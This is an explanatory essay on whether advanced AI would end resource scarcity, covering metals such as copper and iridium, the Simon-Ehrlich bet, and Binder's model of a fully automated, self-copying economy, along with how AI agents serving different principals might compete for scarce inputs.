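# Resource Scarcity Under Advanced AI, and How Competing AI Systems Could Share Scarce Inputs

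## What "unlimited" could mean, and why scarcity matters for AI

Resource scarcity under advanced AI is the question of what would stay in short supply if machines could do most or all of the work of production, and how AI systems working for different people would divide it. Some people expect the question to resolve itself. They think enough machine intelligence and robots would make resources effectively unlimited, so these AI systems would have nothing to compete for.

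Elon Musk's version is probably the best known. Fore (2026), in *Elon Musk says money might ‘not even matter’ in the future*, reports Musk's forecast of an "age of abundance" in which humanoid robots produce more than people could possibly consume and will build a castle for anyone who wants one. Pueyo, in *Infinite Intelligence Solves Most Problems*, goes further and predicts a world without limits on energy, food, land or raw materials. Pueyo adds that most wars grow out of scarcity and would end with it. (A reader replied under the essay that wars are more often about glory, religion or who gets to rule.)

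Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, makes a more careful claim. In his talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) asked what would happen to conflict if humanity suddenly had a thousand times as many resources. A later essay with the same title, published in *AI Prospects*, sets out the reasoning. Suppose two parties each hold half of everything, and each doubling of a party's holdings is worth the same to it (logarithmic utility, U = ln(Q)). If the total grows by 50%, an even split gives each party a gain of ln 1.5, about 0.41, while a party that seized 90% would gain ln 2.7, about 0.99, more than twice as much. If the total grows by a factor of 1,000, the even split gives ln 1,000, about 6.9, and the 90% share gives ln 1,800, about 7.5. Seizing the larger share then adds less than a tenth to the gain, and it risks a war that could destroy everything.

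However, the extra gain from greed is 0.59 in both cases, and has shrunk only relative to the gain from sharing. Drexler concedes in a footnote that a plain logarithmic model misses this, so the argument requires decision-makers to judge both outcomes in a single step from where they stand today. It also requires that each further unit matter less to them. An insatiable goal is one that more resources always serve further. If an AI system had such a goal, and valued resources in strict proportion to their quantity, then moving from 50% to 90% of the enlarged total would be worth 400 times everything that existed at the start.

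### Three readings of "unlimited"

Claims that a resource is "unlimited" conflate three meanings. On the stock reading, the world cannot run out of the resource. On the price reading, another unit costs close to nothing. On the no-harm reading, there is so much that nobody's use leaves anyone else worse off. Each can be true while the other two are false, as examples involving water show.

In a coastal town that drinks desalinated seawater, the stock reading holds because the town will never use up the ocean. But desalination takes a plant and a lot of energy, so every litre costs money, and when the plant is running at full capacity on a hot day, filling one household's swimming pool lowers the water pressure for others. Inland, a farming town pumps from a shallow aquifer and charges residents a flat fee. The price reading holds because an extra litre costs them nothing, but the pumping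 lowers the water table, dries up the neighbours' wells, and may eventually empty the aquifer. A small desert settlement sits above a huge body of ancient groundwater that rain no longer refills. The stock is finite and pumping from that depth is expensive. Only the no-harm reading holds there, because a few hundred people could draw on the water all their lives without noticeably lowering the level in each other's wells.

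For rivalry between AI systems, the no-harm reading is the one that matters, but people tend to argue for it by showing that one of the other readings is true. Data centres in Texas may come into conflict with their neighbours over water even though the state has a long coastline. *AI doesn't end scarcity. It relocates it* (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026) reports that these data centres' water use could grow from 49 billion gallons in 2025 to as much as 399 billion a year by 2030. That growth wouldn't change how much water the planet has, but it could leave less for others who use the same reservoir.

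A low price is no better a guide to abundance. In the theoretical model of *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, Song (2026) counts a machine-made good as abundant only if total spending on it shrinks towards zero, because that spending measures the other resources the good still absorbs. If the price falls from a dollar to a cent and people buy 50 times as much, spending halves, which frees resources for other uses. If they buy 100 times as much, spending stays the same and no resources are freed. If they buy 200 times as much, spending doubles, and the good absorbs twice as many other resources as before.

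Computing may be going this way. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviews two economists, Alex Imas of Google DeepMind and Phil Trammell of the research group Epoch. One example in the interview is the H100, an Nvidia AI chip, which cost more to rent in mid-2026 than three years earlier, even though the world had far more and better chips by then. The price rose because smarter models had made an hour of chip time worth more.

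### Some terms

A good is rival if using it leaves less for others. A tonne of copper in one cable can't also be used in another, and an hour of chip time spent on one job isn't available for others. A mathematical proof is non-rival because any number of people can use it at once. AI is very good at producing non-rival goods, but it needs rival goods such as chips and copper to run.

A stock is an amount that exists at one moment, such as the copper in a mine. A flow is an amount per unit of time, such as the sunlight that falls on a field each day. People can exhaust a stock. A flow that never ends, such as sunlight, can still be too small, because people can't use a later day's supply early.

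Published figures for how much of a mineral is "left" usually count only reserves, which are deposits worth mining at today's prices and with today's methods. Resources also include deposits that may become worth mining, some of which geologists expect to find but haven't yet. The US Geological Survey describes reserves as a "working inventory" that mining companies build up as they need it (USGS, 2026). World copper reserves were about 280 million tonnes in 1970. Miners have since produced about 712 million tonnes, yet reserves in 2024 were 980 million. Because reserves can grow even as copper is mined, dividing them by yearly use does not show when copper will run out.

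Land area, by contrast, is a fixed factor, an input to production whose quantity nobody can increase. Owners of a fixed factor can often collect a scarcity rent, which is income from owning something whose supply cannot expand to meet demand. For example, the landlord of a shop beside a busy station collects a scarcity rent because nobody can build a second shop in the same spot.

However, the owners of a fixed supply keep collecting rent only while people want more than that supply can provide. Song simulates an economy with a fixed quantity of computing power and a fixed demand for what it produces. As productivity rises, the rent on the computing power falls from 64.28 units to almost nothing. In a companion simulation, computing power sets a hard ceiling on output and people keep wanting more than the ceiling allows, so the rent rises from 445.50 to 606.53. The sizes of these changes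 mean little, because they come from an invented economy in a paper that Song wrote with extensive help from AI tools, but the distinction between the two cases is sound.

Full automation means that machines can do all the work needed for production, including building more machines. No industry is fully automated yet. According to the Patel interview, capital earns only about half of the value of American computers and electronics when the whole supply chain is counted, and people's work earns the other half. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) concludes that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, because machines could then copy themselves. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that such an economy could double its output roughly every year. Ten doublings multiply output by 1,024, so Drexler's thousandfold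 increase would take about a decade if there were enough inputs.

An endowment is what each party has before any trade. In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman floats the idea of endowing everyone on Earth with a "compute budget" to spend on AI. Endowments do much to determine who gets what, even when everyone faces the same prices. Suppose, in Song's model, that people buy machine-made goods and then spend half of what they have left on the use of land. Each person's share of the land's use is then the average of their share of purchasing power from sources other than land and their share of land owned. Someone with 10% of that purchasing power and 30% of the land gets 20% of the use.

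### Where writers disagree

Pueyo argues for an end to scarcity by tracing supply chains back to their basic inputs. Food production requires land, fertiliser, machinery and transport. Fertiliser and machinery in turn require mines, energy and labour. Pueyo eventually reduces these requirements to four scarce inputs: land, raw materials, energy and human work. He treats human work as essentially intelligence, which he argues has long made the other three cheaper. In 1800 a person had to work five hours to pay for an hour of lighting, and now it takes less than a second of work. Aluminium was once so hard to obtain that royalty used it in place of silver.

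This is persuasive as a history of prices, and AI may well continue the trend, but the argument that scarcity will end relies on some large assumptions. To get around the finite supply of elements such as neodymium, Pueyo proposes transmutation, turning one element into another, once energy costs nothing. The argument then depends entirely on free energy. Pueyo also observes that people pay to live close to family, friends and possible partners, and terraforming Mars would not create more homes near them.

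Other writers expect physical limits to remain. Binder, interviewed in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, argues that thermodynamics limits the speed of physical growth, but does not regard raw materials as a hard barrier. Musk arguably expects limits too. In a post quoted in Business Today's *Could AI make money irrelevant?* (2026), he wrote that "Mass and energy will take the place of dollars." Money works only if its supply is limited, so even in this forecast people and machines would have to economise on mass and energy.

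Others expect scarcity to shift to different goods. In *Three Observations*, Altman predicts that many goods will become far cheaper, while luxuries and the few naturally limited resources, such as land, may rise in price by even more. Candelon and colleagues see scarcity moving to grid connections, gas turbines and transformers, and to live events that machines cannot reproduce. Imas expects people to keep paying for things because a human made them. In one of Imas's experiments, people bidding real money valued an art print much more highly when they believed a person rather than an AI had made it. Among participants told that 500 copies existed, the human print lost much of its premium, while the price of the AI print did not change.

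Trammell is not convinced that spending will settle there. Trammell suggests that a Mongolian economist in the distant past might have predicted that automation would give people all the horses, yogurt and yurts they could use, after which they would spend everything else on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed negligible. The abundance claim therefore depends on whether people's wants are satisfied faster than new uses for resources appear. Imas says that economists do not have the data on consumer demand to tell. The same condition would also have to hold for AI systems' goals.

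### Why it matters whom an AI works for

Suppose a hospital has ten AI agents but only enough computing power to run six. Someone at the hospital ranks the ten jobs, and the four lowest-ranked jobs wait. The delay is a nuisance, but it is a planning problem with one person in charge.

A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. A house seller is the principal of an estate agent, and someone who asks an AI assistant to book a specialist is the assistant's principal. If the ten agents have ten principals, nobody has the authority to rank the jobs, and each agent does its work well by getting its own principal to the front of the queue. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025) gives everyday examples of agents helping their users compete for jobs, educational places or tickets to popular events. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) warns that agents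 of well-resourced users could consistently take the scarce appointment slots, and suggests that platforms might respond with caps or priority queues.

Making each AI more faithful to its user does not help with this. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that aligning agents with different actors cannot prevent conflict if the actors' interests diverge. It distinguishes miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, from conflict, where their goals differ. Better communication can fix miscoordination, but if two agents both want the last ticket, one user will go without it however well the agents communicate.

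Both principals may even be using the same company's assistant, a situation the law does not yet adequately address. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) cites the view that agency law deals more with an agent's duty to a particular principal than with conflicts among principals. One remedy is to get every principal's consent, which is unworkable for a system with millions of users.

Outcomes also depend on how scarce the resource is. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven small language models repeatedly decide whether to try for a shared resource without knowing its capacity, which ranged from one to six models. The most elaborate version used a mix of models that adapted to results and formed groups. They overloaded the resource 91.5% of the time when it had room for only one model, but almost never when it had room for more than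 about 60% of them.

Johnson also found that the simplest agents did best when places were short, but this finding deserves some suspicion. Johnson had set each simple agent to try with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents, which built in the correct ration that the sophisticated agents had to discover. The game also rewarded agents for staying away from a crowded resource, whereas a patient who fails to get an appointment receives no such reward. The finding is better evidence for telling agents how much there is to share than for keeping them simple.

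The economics writer Noah Smith, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025), would reduce the shortage itself and minimise real competition between humans and AIs over scarce resources. How far anyone could do that depends on the resource. Metals, a self-copying industrial economy, Earth's energy budget, land, the Sun, and the chips and electricity that ran short in 2026 each test the claim of unlimited resources differently. For whatever stays scarce, AI systems with different principals could hold auctions, bargain, or follow rules for a common pool, which is a resource that many can draw on and deplete.

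## Metals: the Simon-Ehrlich bet and the copper needs of a larger economy

The idea that enough intelligence can overcome any shortage of materials is much older than the current AI boom. Its best-known test is a bet that the economist Julian Simon made in 1980 with Paul Ehrlich, a biologist who thought population growth would soon exhaust the planet's resources. Simon had publicly offered to bet $10,000 that raw materials outside government control would not rise in price in the long run.

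*Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), by Hannah Ritchie at Our World in Data, explains the terms of the bet. Simon let Ehrlich choose the materials, and Ehrlich picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. They put $200 on each metal and agreed to compare its inflation-adjusted prices in September 1980 and September 1990. If copper fell by 24%, for example, Ehrlich would owe Simon 24% of $200, or $48, and if it rose by 24%, Simon would owe Ehrlich the same amount. All five metals became cheaper, tin and tungsten by more than 60%, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.

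### How much of it was luck

Simon's claim was about the long run, and ten years is a short time in metal markets. A recession, a cartel or a war can move prices for years for reasons that have little to do with how much metal is left in the ground. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, re-ran the bet for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61% of the 98 bets, and the 1980s were among his 15 worst periods. The periods overlap heavily, so they amount to only about ten independent decades. When Ritchie looked at each metal separately, one decade at a time, the two men came out roughly even.

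The size of the price changes is more informative than the number of wins. In the study by Kiel and colleagues, the five metals gained an average of 10.5% over ten years, or about 1% a year, and 13.8% over 25 years, or about half a percent a year. Yet the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year as in 1900, and 250 times as much nickel, according to Our World in Data. If these metals had been close to running out, such growth should have pushed their prices up much further.

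The same record counts against the expectation that metals will become almost free. If people buy 40 times as much copper at about the same price, they spend about 40 times as much on it. By Song's spending test, copper has moved away from abundance since 1900.

### How a shortage can create supply

Simon expected scarcity to trigger the responses that would end it. If factories want more copper than the mines produce, the price rises, and deposits that were too poor or too remote to mine become profitable. Some resources therefore become reserves before anyone has found new copper. Mining companies also explore more and try new ways to extract metal from ore. Engineers design products that contain less copper, scrap dealers find it worthwhile to strip old wiring, and some customers switch to another material. The new mines, methods and designs outlast the shortage, so the price can fall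 back to its old level or lower.

The fall in copper prices in the 1980s fits this account. The Adam Smith Institute's *A little detail about the Simon Ehrlich bet* attributes it to a new extraction method, at a time when all copper came from sulphide ores. Ingenuity of this kind literally creates resources by turning rock that nobody could profitably process into ore.

New methods can also make miners dependent on new inputs, though. Miners now obtain more than 15% of the world's newly mined copper by dissolving it out of the ore with sulphuric acid. *Acid test* (2026), a news report on the International Energy Agency's latest minerals outlook, describes a shortage of the acid. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in February 2026 cut off about half of the world's seaborne trade in sulphur, which producers use to make the acid, and China banned acid exports from May. Some copper producers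 were down to 30 to 60 days of supplies.

Exploration also responds slowly to high prices. S&P Global's *Copper Discoveries Lag as Industry Focuses on Expansion Over Addition* (2026) reports no major new copper deposit from 2025, even though prices were high that year. Companies spent 43% of their copper exploration budgets around existing mines, where they already had roads and knew the geology, and 25% exploring new ground. The average drilling depth has increased by nearly half since 2010, to about 600 metres. A new deposit takes an average of 17.5 years to go from discovery to production.

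These figures are less damaging to Simon's case than they look. S&P Global's count of the copper in major deposits discovered since 1990 grew by 37 million tonnes over the latest year, mostly because companies expanded deposits they already had. Miners extracted about 23 million tonnes in 2025, so the known supply is still growing faster than people are using it.

### Why poorer ore costs more

The physical objection to Simon concerns ore grade, the share of the ore that is metal. Average copper ore contained roughly 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today, according to Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). The ore needed to produce a tonne of copper has therefore risen from about 50 tonnes to about 200. Miners have to dig, haul and crush all of it, so halving the grade roughly doubles the energy and machinery they need per tonne of copper.

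Smelting is an exception. A mill first concentrates the ore to a standard strength of about 30% copper, so smelting takes the same energy however poor the original rock was. For this reason, one study that Binder cites found that halving the grade raises energy use across the whole supply chain by only about half. Another found that it more than doubles energy use in mining and milling alone, because poorer ores often need finer grinding. Binder's inverse rule, under which energy use doubles, lies between the two.

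Average ore grades can fall because good ore is running out, but they also fall when a better method makes poor rock worth mining, so falling grades alone don't prove scarcity. Miners now process four times as much ore per tonne of copper as they did in 1900, yet the long-run price has barely changed, so better technology must have offset nearly all of the extra work.

This may stop being possible at some point. In 1976 the geologist Brian Skinner argued that scarce metals such as copper and nickel occur in rock in two very different forms, with little in between. In ores with a grade of roughly 0.1% or more, the metal forms separate mineral grains, which a mill can crush loose and then float off in a froth. In ordinary rock, single atoms of the metal replace other atoms inside silicate crystals, and crushing cannot release them. A processor would have to destroy the crystals chemically,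 which Binder estimates would take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Geologists call this jump in energy use the mineralogical barrier.

Iron and aluminium have no such barrier because they are among the main ingredients of ordinary rock. Aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust by mass. As the best ores run out, miners can move to slightly poorer ones and eventually to common clays, so their costs rise gradually.

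### Copper for an economy ten times as large

Binder estimates how far copper grades would fall if the economy grew to 2, 5 or 10 times its present size and technology stayed the same. People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper so far, and Binder assumes that nearly all of it is still in use in buildings, cables and machines, so doubling the economy would take roughly another 800 million tonnes. Miners tend to use the better ore first. For a doubled economy, the marginal grade, that of the last and poorest ore needed, would be about 0.37%, compared with 0.5% today. Dividing 0.5% by 0.37% gives about 1.4, so a tonne of copper from that ore would take about 1.4 times as much mining equipment as a tonne does now.

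| Size of economy | Copper still to be mined (million tonnes) | Marginal ore grade | Ore per tonne of copper | Mining capital per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | – | 0.5% | 200 tonnes | 1.0× |
| 2× | 800 | 0.37% | 270 tonnes | 1.4× |
| 5× | 3,200 | 0.25% | 400 tonnes | 2.0× |
| 10× | 7,200 | 0.15% | 670 tonnes | 3.3× |

The grades and capital figures are Binder's. The other two columns are calculated from them, assuming that mills recover all the copper in the ore.

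Today's reserves alone would cover the first doubling. *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026), the US Geological Survey's annual summary for the metal, reports that known deposits held about 1.5 billion tonnes of unmined copper in 2015, including reserves at the time, and that geologists expected undiscovered deposits to hold another 3.5 billion. An economy five times as large would use up all the known copper and about half of the undiscovered copper.

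A tenfold economy would need 7.2 billion tonnes of copper, well over the 5 billion in both categories together. The true total is probably higher than 5 billion, since the USGS's *Assessment of Undiscovered Copper Resources of the World, 2015* covers only the two most important types of deposit. But the marginal ore would have a grade of 0.15%, which is below the 0.2% that Binder gives as the practical floor for ordinary milling and close to Skinner's barrier. Binder accepts that the smooth trend probably breaks down at this point, so the figure of 3.3 could be far too low for the last of the copper.

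Binder's calculation, however, leaves out the new methods that Simon was counting on. The tenfold economy would multiply the ore needed per tonne of copper by about 3.3. Miners have coped with a fourfold increase since 1900, but they had more than a century to do it. Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double every year, which would make it ten times as large in less than four years. Even the first 800 million tonnes would take 35 years to mine at today's rate. The optimistic case is that AI would speed up invention and mine construction as much as it sped up demand, but the decades since 1900 give no evidence of whether it would.

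### Other metals, and what can replace them

Binder makes similar estimates for other metals, again assuming today's technology and no substitution.

| Metal | Mining capital per tonne at 2× | At 5× | At 10× | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0× | 1.2× | 1.4× | Building enough mines and transport |
| Aluminium | 1.0× | 1.2× | 1.4× | Energy for smelting |
| Nickel | 1.5× | 2.5× | 4.0× | Very little of it is in rich ore |
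| Dysprosium | 1.7× | 4.0× | 7.0× | It comes mixed with other rare earths |
| Iridium | 1.7× | 4.0× | 7.0× | Tiny output from very few deposits |

These numbers are rough. Dysprosium and iridium have identical rows even though they have almost nothing in common geologically, which suggests that the values reflect a judgement about "severe" cases more than a measurement. Binder also says that the appendix they come from was written with heavy AI assistance and is less polished than the main text. The ranking is more reliable than the exact values, and even the higher figures for bulk metals slow overall economic growth only slightly in Binder's model.

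Dysprosium lets the strong magnets in motors keep working at high temperatures. It is a small part of the rare earths, metals that occur together in fixed proportions, so a producer has to mine and process 50 to 100 times as much material as the dysprosium it wants, then sell or discard the rest. Motors can use ferrite magnets instead, but these store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy for their size.

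Iridium is far rarer. The world produces only 7 to 8 tonnes a year. Electrolysers split water to make hydrogen, and one kind needs about 400 kilograms of iridium per gigawatt of capacity, so a year's output would supply fewer than 20 gigawatts. But alkaline electrolysers use none. Cobalt may also prove replaceable. Its production is hard to expand because almost all of it is a by-product of copper and nickel mining, but battery makers already sell large numbers of cobalt-free batteries.

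The most likely new source of nickel is the ocean floor. Potato-sized lumps of metal-rich rock called polymetallic nodules lie on the seabed 4 to 6 kilometres down, where vehicles could vacuum them up without drilling or blasting. According to Binder, nodules in the Pacific's Clarion-Clipperton Zone hold about 270 million tonnes of nickel, roughly twice the reserves on land. They also hold about 230 million tonnes of copper, but that is only about ten years of current mine output. Nobody had mined nodules commercially as of 2025, mainly because the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining in international waters, had not finished its rules.

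Aluminium is the best protection against a copper shortage. An aluminium wire conducts 61% as well as a copper wire of the same thickness, so it needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current. But aluminium has a third of copper's density, so the thicker wire weighs about half as much. Most overhead power lines are already aluminium. Motors and transformers with aluminium windings are about 1.3 times as large and heavy as those with copper, which would be inconvenient in a cramped machine but acceptable in most factories. Flanagan lists other replacements, such as optical fibre for telephone lines and plastic for water pipes.

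Aluminium limits how high the price of copper can rise for most electrical uses, because buyers will switch to it if copper becomes too expensive, even though it requires thicker wires and bigger motors. But smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity, so replacing a tonne of copper wire with half a tonne of aluminium takes about 7.5 megawatt-hours. An economy with cheap electricity could do this on a huge scale, whereas in one that was short of electricity, easing the copper shortage would make the electricity shortage worse.

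### The copper market in 2026

Copper prices have been volatile this year. In London, copper reached a record $14,779 a tonne on 8 September, while traders were guessing whether the United States would tax imports, as Mining Weekly's *Copper set to test $15 000 as investors await US data* (2026) reported. By 30 November the New York price had fallen about 20% from its own September record, to $5.46 a pound, or about $12,040 a tonne. Morningstar's *Comex Copper Ends the Month 15.43% Lower at $5.4620* (2026) records the biggest monthly fall since 2011. The New York price was still nearly 5% higher than a year earlier. The amount of copper in the ground can't have changed much between September and November, so these swings are poor evidence of depletion, yet many bets on the price would have had a different winner in September than in November.

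Forecasters nevertheless expect supply to be tight for years. S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026) predicts that annual demand will rise from 28 million tonnes in 2025 to 42 million in 2040, and that supply could fall 10 million tonnes short. This is after counting recycled copper, which the company's *Copper supply gap to widen 24% by 2040 as electrification accelerates* (2026) expects to more than double to 10 million tonnes. Several large mining companies helped pay for the study, and they benefit if governments believe the world needs more mines. According to *Acid test*, the International Energy Agency expects demand to grow by only about 7 million tonnes by 2040, half as much as S&P Global expects. The agency still expects supply from the mines now planned to fall about 25% short in 2035, down from 30% in the previous year's forecast.

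A forecast shortfall of this kind assumes that buyers and miners don't react to it. Buyers can't use more copper than is available, so in practice the price would rise until some of them went without or switched to aluminium and more mines opened. The forecasts are best read as estimates of how much buyers and miners will have to adjust.

AI's direct share of this demand is still small. *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (Van de Graaf, 2025) cites an estimate that data centres will use more than half a million tonnes of copper a year by 2030, up to 2% of the world total. Humanoid robots could use about 1.6 million tonnes a year by 2040, according to *AI to boost copper demand 50% by 2040*, a news report on the S&P Global study. None of these forecasts assumes full automation, which would increase demand far more by enlarging the whole economy.

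### Which metals could be "unlimited"

Judged by total stock, iron and aluminium are unlimited for most practical purposes, since even an economy ten times larger would not come close to exhausting them. Copper meets that standard for the first doubling or two of the economy, but after that only if aluminium replaces it in much of its use. For iridium and dysprosium, the amount producers can extract each year is a more pressing limit than the total stock.

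The price reading fails for all of these metals. More than a century of invention has kept the prices of the five metals in the bet roughly level but has not brought any of them close to zero, and smelting aluminium will always take a lot of energy.

The claim that one user's consumption does not harm others is closest to true for iron. If one AI system's factories used enormous amounts, other users would need only slightly more equipment to mine their own. A very large user of copper would push everyone else onto poorer ore, although they could limit the harm by switching to aluminium. One buyer could take a whole year's output of iridium, and the others would have to redesign their machines.

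Even a metal that is plentiful in the ground may be unavailable to some buyers. China refines 80 to 90% of the world's gallium, and data centres could account for more than a tenth of gallium demand by 2030. Van de Graaf recounts that China restricted gallium exports in 2023 and later restricted several other metals, including tungsten, one of the five in the bet. Simon's original offer had covered only materials that governments did not control.

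## A fully automated economy that builds copies of itself

At 3% growth a year, an economy takes 78 years to become ten times as large, which leaves plenty of time to find more copper or learn to use less. According to the industrial explosion thesis, full automation would cut those decades to a few years. Today a new factory needs workers, who can't be manufactured, so there is little point in building factories much faster than the workforce grows. According to Binder, people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If robots could do the work, factories could build the robots too, and nearly all output could go into further growth.

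The economy's growth rate would then be limited physically, by how quickly the existing factories, mines and power stations could produce another set of themselves. *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates this from government statistics, assuming full automation but no other new technology.

### What an input-output table records

An input-output table lists what every industry buys from every other industry. The column for aluminium smelting, for example, shows how much electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The US government surveys businesses every five years to build its tables, and the latest detailed set covers 2017. Binder uses 398 industries from that set, along with companion tables of the buildings and equipment each industry owns. The companion tables also show how fast these assets wear out, typically 10 to 20% a year for equipment and 2 to 4% for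 structures.

The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder reports that he came within a couple of percentage points. Production methods had little time to change in those five years, whereas Binder applies the same kind of table to an economy that would look very different from the one the survey measured.

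### A toy economy with 100 machines

Imagine an economy with two industries and 100 identical machines. A machine in the steelworks makes 10 tonnes of steel a year. A machine in the workshop uses 10 tonnes of steel a year to build one new machine. A tenth of all machines wear out each year, and nobody consumes anything.

The best arrangement puts 50 machines in each industry. The steelworks makes 500 tonnes of steel, and the workshop turns it into 50 new machines. Ten of them replace worn-out machines and the other 40 enlarge the economy, so it grows at a rate of 0.4 a year. With 60 machines in the steelworks and 40 in the workshop, 200 tonnes of steel would go to waste and the economy would gain only 30 machines. With 40 in the steelworks and 60 in the workshop, there would be enough steel for only 40 new machines, so the gain would again be 30.

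Binder solves the same problem for 398 industries at once. For every product, this equation has to balance:

output = amount used up in production + replacement of worn-out equipment + growth rate × equipment in place

For the toy economy's machines, the equation is 50 = 0 + 10 + 0.4 × 100. For steel, it is 500 = 500 + 0 + 0, because the workshop uses all the steel. The maximum self-copying rate is the growth rate at which every equation balances while all industries grow at the same rate. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to compute it, and only one mix of industries achieves it.

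These rates are for continuous growth, in which new machines start work as soon as they are finished. A rate of 0.4 therefore adds 49% over a year, and the doubling time is 0.693 divided by the rate, or 1.7 years.

The mix of output that would make a self-copying US economy grow fastest is heavily industrial. Binder finds that machinery would make up about 17% of output, up from 1% today, and construction nearly 20%, up from under 5%. Robots and data centres together would account for less than 2%.

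### From free labour to a realistic rate

*The AI Industrial Explosion* starts from an idealised economy in which labour costs nothing, then adds one complication at a time. The results depend on how many hours the factories run. "Emergency" utilisation means they run around the clock, as in a wartime mobilisation, with realistic stops for maintenance.

| What the calculation includes | Rate at today's hours | Doubling time | Rate at emergency hours | Doubling time |
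|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 1.1 years | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Adding robots and computing | 0.56 | 1.2 years | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Adding dearer mining and fuel | 0.51 | 1.4 years | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Adding construction delays | 0.45 | 1.5 years | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Subtracting consumption | 0.23 | 3.0 years | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Robots slow growth very little because they would pay for themselves so quickly. Binder assumes that a humanoid robot costs $30,000 and does work worth $30 an hour almost without a break. It would earn about $260,000 a year and repay its cost in six weeks. The computing would be cheaper still. One server, with its share of the data centre, costs about $425,000 and could replace more than a hundred workers, if a common estimate of the human brain's computing power is right. (The plausible range for that estimate spans a factor of 10,000.)

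Binder also writes that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing would not change the growth rate significantly. The detailed results in *The AI Industrial Explosion* don't really support this. At ten times the cost, the growth rate at emergency hours falls from 0.79 to 0.46, and the doubling time rises from about eleven months to a year and a half. That is a big change, though growth would still be extraordinarily fast by historical standards.

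Construction delays matter more in a fast-growing economy. Steel in a half-built factory produces nothing, and if everything else doubles every year, a builder who waits two years misses two doublings. The table uses assumed average delays of one month before equipment becomes useful and six months before structures do. Since builders add materials gradually, a six-month average corresponds to about a year of construction. Most factories take one to two years today, although Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days.

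Mines could take longer than other structures. Binder uses the same six-month average wait for both, but new copper deposits now take well over a decade to reach production. A robot workforce might avoid much of that delay, and the estimate depends on it doing so.

The last row of the table subtracts what people consume, based on a standard economic model in which a planner weighs consumption now against more consumption later. Binder does not put much trust in any particular savings rate, partly because competition would push the rate up. Suppose two countries start out equal and could both grow at 0.8 a year, but one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half. After two years, the first has more than twice the output of the second. AI systems with different principals would face the same pressure, because any system that let its principal spend freely would fall behind the others.

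Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for other rich countries with coarser data and got rates from 0.39 for Germany to 0.68 for France. Ireland and the United Kingdom were left out because their data looked unreliable. The United States came out at 0.54, exactly the average, so the American figures are not peculiar to American industry.

### Why oil runs short first

The metal depletion described earlier hardly affects these results. Suppose one of the toy economy's 100 machines worked in a mine. If the ore became twice as hard to mine, the mine would need a second machine, and the other 98 could keep doing almost the same work. Binder puts mining at only about 1% of output. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc all took five times as much mining equipment per tonne, the self-copying rate would fall from 0.788 to 0.780.

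Oil and gas are still a concern because they use far more equipment than any other kind of mining. A fivefold increase in their equipment needs would lower the rate to 0.58, and a tenfold increase to 0.41.

Oil also gets used up in a way that metal doesn't, because engines and furnaces burn most of it. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts past extraction at 1,572 billion barrels and the amount still recoverable at about 1,500 billion. To estimate how much oil it takes to build an economy, Binder takes investment's share of world output, about 25%, and multiplies it by 1.5 to 2, because building things uses that many times as much energy per dollar as the average activity. That gives 38 to 50% of the oil extracted so far. Binder settles on about a third, or 500 billion barrels, presumably because some of what people built has since worn out.

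Doubling the world's buildings and equipment would therefore take another 500 billion barrels, plus the oil that vehicles, boilers and chemical plants used in the meantime. Binder puts the total at 700 billion to 1 trillion barrels, which the remaining oil could cover. But a fivefold economy would need 2.5 to 3.5 trillion barrels. There would barely be enough even if companies learned to extract oil from kerogen shale, a rock that yields oil only when heated. No plausible amount of oil could support a tenfold economy built with today's methods.

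Natural gas would last much longer, since people have extracted only 16% of the recoverable total, and coal could support many doublings. But burning that much of either would do enormous damage to the climate, so the economy would more likely electrify. Electric motors waste much less energy than engines, but supplying energy from solar panels, batteries and reactors takes more equipment than supplying it from fossil fuels. Using costs projected for 2030, Binder finds a self-copying rate of 0.45 for a grid run on solar panels with four-hour batteries and 0.50 for a nuclear grid, compared with 0.79 for fossil fuels at today's costs.

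This makes the headline figure of 0.59 look somewhat optimistic. It assumes that mining and fuel need twice as much equipment as today, which lowers the rate only to 0.70 before construction delays. An economy without fossil fuels would start from about 0.45 or 0.50, and delays would lower that further. The calculation also includes only four hours of storage, which wouldn't last a night, and leaves out extra transmission lines and backup. Binder acknowledges that doubling times without fossil fuels would be closer to two years than one. The economy would still grow very fast, but its growth would depend on how much electricity it could get.

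### Getting there from today's economy

The self-copying rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has too many shops and offices and too few foundries and machine tool makers. Binder modelled the shift to the right mix as a planning problem in which consumption stays at or above its present level and each industry's output is limited by its equipment.

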